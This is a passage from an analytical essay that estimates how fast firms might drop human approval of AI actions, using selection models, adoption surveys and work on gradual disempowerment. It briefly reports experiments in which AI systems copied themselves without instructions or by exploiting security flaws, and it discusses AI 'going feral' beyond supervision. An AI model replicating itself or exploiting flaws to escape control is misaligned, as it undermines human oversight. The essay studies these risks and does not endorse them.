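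Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Blind selection in the wild often favours selfishness, but dog breeders control which animals reproduce, and many have bred for obedience and low aggression. AI developers also borrow from each other and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas blind evolution mostly works through small changes passed down separate lines of descent.

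Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that something domesticated can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. The result depends on what the people doing the selecting want. Aircraft have become safer under competition because passengers care about crashes, airlines publish their safety records and regulators set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

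This analogy works less well when the person choosing the AI does not bear the harm. An airline passenger has a strong interest in safety, but a firm that buys a purchasing system may care only about its own costs. Even if every buyer chooses knowingly, the industry could end up with AI that nobody would have chosen for it as a whole. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce such unintended results, but see no reason to expect an instinct for dominance to be one of them. Their argument is persuasive against Hendrycks's broad claim about selfish AI, but less so against the concern that AI will develop a narrower trait that helps it sell, such as hiding costly mistakes.

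Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control, and they worry about both. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding can go wrong because developers increasingly judge complex AI by its outward behaviour and so can miss rare failures. For example, if a system places one disastrous order in a million on average, a test of 100,000 orders has a 90% chance of finding none. A firm that placed ten million orders should expect about ten disastrous ones.

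Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a breeder's mistake spreads only as fast as the animals reproduce, while a firm can install a faulty AI in every branch within a day.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but could make the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry and Friederich had already agreed that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve, because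 the line between breeder and ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

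## How fast autonomous AI operation could spread

The hope that people will breed AI for safety depends on firms continuing to supervise it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition discourages this, because strict human oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage and rivals that hand decisions to AI displace firms that don't. This is part of their broader argument that steady improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and governments without any sudden takeover.

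The reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that competition could make misaligned AI much harder to handle. But it calls for a concrete comparison between the strength of the selection pressure and the self-interested reasons people in charge have to keep control. The equations for growth and copying give a rough estimate of that pressure among firms.

### A speed limit from profit differences

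As before, let z be 1 for an autonomous firm and 0 for an approving one, so that its average is the autonomous share x. Its standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)). If autonomy affects growth only through profitability, π, selection changes x at the rate β × Cov(π, z). A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both standard deviations, so

dx/dt = ρβσ√(x(1 − x))

Here σ is the standard deviation of profitability across firms, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between profitability and autonomy.

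As an illustration, let σ be 10 percentage points, β 0.2, ρ 0.3 and x 10%. The square root is then 0.3, and the autonomous share rises by 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 × 0.3, or 0.18 points a year. Comparing this with the two-practice equation shows what profit gap these numbers imply:

Δπ = ρσ/√(x(1 − x))

The profit gap between autonomous firms and other firms is 10 points, so autonomous firms grow 2% a year faster. If that gap lasts, they would take over in about 220 years. If the correlation between autonomy and profit stayed at 0.3 instead, the gap would narrow to 6 points by the time autonomous firms had half the market, and the takeover would take about 310 years.

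Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the formula also gives an upper limit on how fast selection can raise the autonomous share, which can be calculated without data on autonomous firms. With the same σ and β, selection can add at most 0.6 points a year at a share of 10% and 1 point a year at 50%. Even if the share always grew at this limit, it would take 93 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Reaching the limit would require autonomy to account for every difference in profit between firms, with a gap of 33 points between autonomous and other firms at the start.

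The measured inputs give a similar result. With a β of 0.3 and a σ of 5 points (the top of the range for lasting profit differences), a takeover would take at least about 124 years.

But the ceiling assumes that the spread of profits stays the same, and a profitable enough practice would widen it. If other causes of profit had a standard deviation of 10 points and a tenth of the industry gained a 50-point advantage, σ would rise to 18. The ceiling also leaves out growth that does not come from profit, such as expansion paid for by investors.

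### Adding firms that switch

Suppose firms also copy the practice, and the fraction of approving output that switches each year, net of firms that go back to approval, is 30% of the autonomous share. When autonomy has 10% of the market, 3% of approving output switches in a year, which adds 2.7 percentage points to the autonomous share, 15 times as much as growth does. With copying, the takeover time falls from 220 years to about 14.

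The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Takeover by growth alone | Takeover with switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 years | 14 years |
| Pass-through of 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 88 years | 13 years |
| Profit gap of 5 points instead of 10 | 440 years | 14 years |
| Profit gap of 20 points instead of 10 | 110 years | 13 years |
| Switching of 15% a year instead of 30% | 220 years | 26 years |
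| Switching of 60% a year instead of 30% | 220 years | 7 years |

Switching affects the length of the takeover far more than anything else does. If managers copy in proportion to the profit gap, halving the gap also halves switching, and the takeover lasts about 27 years. The last column doesn't show this effect because the table holds switching fixed.

A practice can therefore spread quickly even though competition slowly displaces the firms that resist it. In the worked case, a firm that kept approval after almost every rival had dropped it would lose only 2% of its market share a year, so its share would take about 35 years to halve. The growth gap would have to be about 20% for the share to halve in under four years.

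Managers may still stop requiring approval because they fear falling behind. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes firms that buy standard customer-facing AI defensively, although their competitors have the same product and nobody gains an advantage. If managers treat autonomy the same way, Kulveit and colleagues could be right that firms will give up oversight, even if few firms would have failed had they kept it.

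### What AI has done for profits and growth

The hardest input to measure is the profit gap between firms that let AI act autonomously and firms that require human approval. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms, 35 on adoption and 9 on invention, and describes the spread of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) as still poorly documented. The closest evidence is on deep AI use, which a firm can combine with strict human approval.

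For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and score each company's use of AI from 1 (no current use) to 5 (deeply embedded across the business). They compared each firm's net profit margin at different scores, with fixed effects for the firm and the year. The table shows how much higher margins were at a score of 5 than at a score of 1, and the growth gap that would follow if β were 0.3.

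| Firms | Allowing for trends in each sector | Profit gap | Growth gap | Takeover by growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Yes | 2.6 points | 0.8% | 560 years |
| Technology | No | 5.0 points | 1.5% | 290 years |
| Other | No | 12.6 points | 3.8% | 116 years |
| Other | Yes | 15.0 points | 4.5% | 98 years |

The figures for technology firms are more reliable, because only 19 companies outside that sector had reached a score of 5. Even so, they are correlations. Yu and colleagues point out that successful firms can better afford AI and that good management could raise both AI use and profit.

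Outside technology, firms at the exploration and pilot stages had margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than firms that did not use AI. Yu and colleagues attribute this to costs that come before the benefits. Selection on current profit would therefore slightly disfavor these firms, so they can reach the profitable stage only if their managers or investors are willing to wait.

The study also gives a rough value for ρ. Without controls, AI scores accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in margins, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, compared with the 0.3 assumed in the worked case. A few extreme margins, including one loss of more than eight times revenue, probably lower the correlation, but they also raise σ, to 25 points, so ρσ is less distorted. It is about 1.4 points, roughly half the 3 points in the worked case.

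*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Tania Babina and colleagues that links investment in AI to product innovation and higher firm value. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in US Census data that firms that used AI more broadly performed better.

The productivity advantage from AI seems to depend on whether a firm builds or buys it. Castellacci reports that in one French study, firms that developed AI kept their advantage after controls for the kind of firm that adopts it, while firms that bought AI did not. Any advantage from bought AI may come from what the firm adds to it. Competitors could buy the same commercial assistant as the accounting firm KPMG, but not KPMG's archive of past software migrations. When KPMG connected the two, coding errors fell by half.

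Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a separate survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), American executives reported gains that varied by sector.

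Even the optimistic executives in the four-country survey expected productivity gains too small to shift market share quickly. About 12% of executives expected AI to raise productivity by more than 5% over three years, which Yotzov and colleagues count as a gain of 7.5%. If those firms turned all of that gain into extra sales, they would grow about 2.5 points a year faster than firms with no gain. A group of such firms that started with 10% of the market would have 10.7% after three years.

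### How quickly firms take up AI

Surveys of AI use help estimate switching because, like Mansfield's data, they count firms rather than output. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Census Bureau then broadened its question to cover any business function, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the newer results. The table adds figures from Yotzov and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues, and shows the logistic speed calculated from each pair of observations.

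| Firms counted | Start | End | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (late 2025) | about 50% |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) | 50% |
| UK firms using any AI | 61% (early 2025) | 71% (around the end of 2025) | 60% |
| S&P 500 firms with a score of 4 or 5 | 5% (2022) | 21% (2025) | 54% |

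The speeds are surprisingly similar, even though the surveys define AI use so differently that they give different levels of it. These speeds imply a takeover time of 7 to 9 years and are near the top of the 29% to 59% range estimated from the innovations Mansfield studied. If the profit gap for deep AI use in technology firms is 5 points and β is 0.3, growth would add only 1.5% a year to a speed of 50% or more.

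Counting firms understates the share of the economy that uses AI, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use at 18% of American firms but 32% when weighted by employment. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026. But use can be light. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

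### How often AI acts without approval

The most direct evidence on autonomy comes from an AI developer's own records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls, single actions by an AI agent such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

The remaining 27% is not an estimate of the autonomous share x, because nearly half the calls were for software engineering and a person might check an agent's work after it finished. A person can also be involved without approving each action. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

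Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These users had all signed up within the previous five months, so if individuals changed their habits, it took them less than five months. But part of the difference could come from cautious users giving up the product sooner.

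Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works. A firm that did the same would count as autonomous under the definition used here, but its managers would still have some control. The spread of autonomous operation is therefore not the same as the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

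A firm can automate a task and still require human approval. Anthropic found in 2025 that 77% of businesses' use of its models through its programming interface was automation, where AI does most of the task, but an employee might still check the result before the firm acts on it. Automation has not risen steadily, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found a slight shift back towards collaboration.

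Surveys of managers suggest that opinions are changing faster than practice. In July 2025, the trade publication PYMNTS (2025) found that 12% of firms were using or testing AI agents, and that none of the finance chiefs at these firms would allow an agent substantial or full autonomy. Another PYMNTS survey (2026) found that the share of product chiefs who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. If autonomous operation spread at that speed, it would go from 10% to 90% of the market in about four months. The fall more plausibly reflects a change in what managers say they would accept than a change in how firms operate.

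Official policies may overstate how much approval takes place. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports a survey in which 72% of data chiefs said they would approve critical decisions by AI agents without being able to review the reasoning. Only 11% thought autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking approval by measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit proposals, and whether they catch planted errors.

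If firms adopt autonomous operation as quickly as they have adopted AI, the takeover would last 7 to 9 years. At the slow end of Mansfield's range, it would last about 15. Starting from 1% of the market instead of 10% would add 4 to 8 years. A range of 7 to 15 years seems reasonable for business functions where AI is reliable and mistakes do little harm. It is much less certain for whole industries, because no survey has tracked autonomous operation long enough to show that it spreads like AI use.

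Firms may also stop requiring human approval for reasons other than competition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer tasks. It recommends concentrating human decisions on risky or irreversible actions and relaxing approval for agents that prove reliable. Firms that followed this advice would let AI operate more autonomously even if they had no rivals. A developer could have a similar effect on many firms at once by changing its product's default setting, so the change would not have to spread from one firm to the next.

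### Firms that start without approval

New firms could speed up the spread of autonomous AI operation. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI, but did not measure how autonomously it operated.

In Foster and colleagues' data on American factories, new factories accounted for 26% of employment after ten years. If output followed the same pattern, every new factory were autonomous and no old one changed its practice, the autonomous share of the market would rise from 10% to about 33% in a decade. This increase is more than ten times the increase from growth alone in the worked case, but much smaller than copying at 30% a year would produce. Software firms might enter and expand faster than factories.

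### The cost of mistakes

Autonomy saves the cost of human review but can add the cost of errors a reviewer would have caught. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model the choice between a person and an AI system by adding the expected costs of unreliability, legal compliance and damaged reputation to the ordinary cost of each. AI replaces the person only if its total cost is lower. Because risks differ between tasks, a firm can do best by using AI for some and people for others, even if AI is cheaper to run for all of them.

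For example, suppose that each year autonomy saves a firm 10% of its sales but creates a 5% chance of a failure that costs a full year's sales. The expected loss is 5% of sales, so the expected advantage is half of what the firm sees in a year without a failure. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected advantage would be zero.

Rare failures also make early evidence misleading. If five firms each ran this 5% risk for two years, the chance that none had a failure would be 60%. Rivals would then see a 10-point profit gap and might copy a practice whose true advantage was 5 points. Because copying is the fastest way for the practice to spread, much of an industry could become autonomous before its first serious failure.

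Yu and colleagues cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that supports a slower start. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology that might cause a disaster should be adopted gradually at first, then faster as experience shows the danger to be small. A firm that considers only its own profit may adopt it sooner, especially if others would bear part of the damage.

### Changes that would alter the estimate

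*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. Progress affects the estimate here because it could change the 10-point profit gap.

Cheaper AI does not automatically widen that gap. If the AI cost of an order falls from $1 to 10 cents while human review costs $1, dropping the review still saves $1. The gap widens if firms respond by letting AI make many more decisions, each of which would need review. If the gap in the worked case grew by 20% a year until it reached 50 points, growth alone would complete the takeover in about 48 years instead of 220. Copying at 30% a year would still be much faster.

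Firms could grow more easily if they needed computing power instead of new staff and buildings. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and capital spending, and suggest that most firms rent AI as a running cost. In the earlier model of investment and customer response, the investment response f rises from 0.6 to 3 if each extra dollar of yearly sales requires 20 cents of equipment instead of a dollar. If customers switch readily (δ = 3), a 10-point cost advantage then produces a growth gap of 15 points, and the takeover takes 29 years instead of 88. If customers switch slowly (δ = 0.3), it still takes about 160 years. Approving firms could rent the same computing power, but they would also have to hire more reviewers as they grew.

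Smooth curves are poor predictors of how autonomous operation spreads in a market where one firm ends up with most of the sales. Suppose ten equal start-ups compete for such a market, three of them are autonomous, and autonomy doubles a firm's chance of winning. Autonomous operation then has a 46% chance of dominating within a few years and a 54% chance of almost disappearing. If each new set of start-ups copied the mix of previous winners over many such contests, the ratio of autonomous to approving firms would double every round. The autonomous share would take between six and seven rounds to rise from 10% to 90%, or more than 60 years if each round lasted a decade.

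Regulation could stop the spread of autonomous operation at any level. If the law required human approval for half of an industry's output, the autonomous share could not exceed 50%, however much more profitable autonomous operation was. But a law that required only a recorded approval might have little effect if reviewers approved everything.

Customers might also insist on supervision, though many already accept AI that acts for them. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports that 16% of people surveyed in 23 markets had used such AI in the past six months, and that security was their greatest concern.

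Insurers could affect many firms at once by charging more to cover those that let AI act without human approval. If the extra premium were 4% of sales, the profit gap in the worked case would fall from 10 points to 6. Growth alone would then take about 370 years. If copying also fell in proportion, growth and copying together would take about 23 years instead of 14. An extra premium above 10% of sales would make human approval more profitable, and both growth and copying would start to spread it again.
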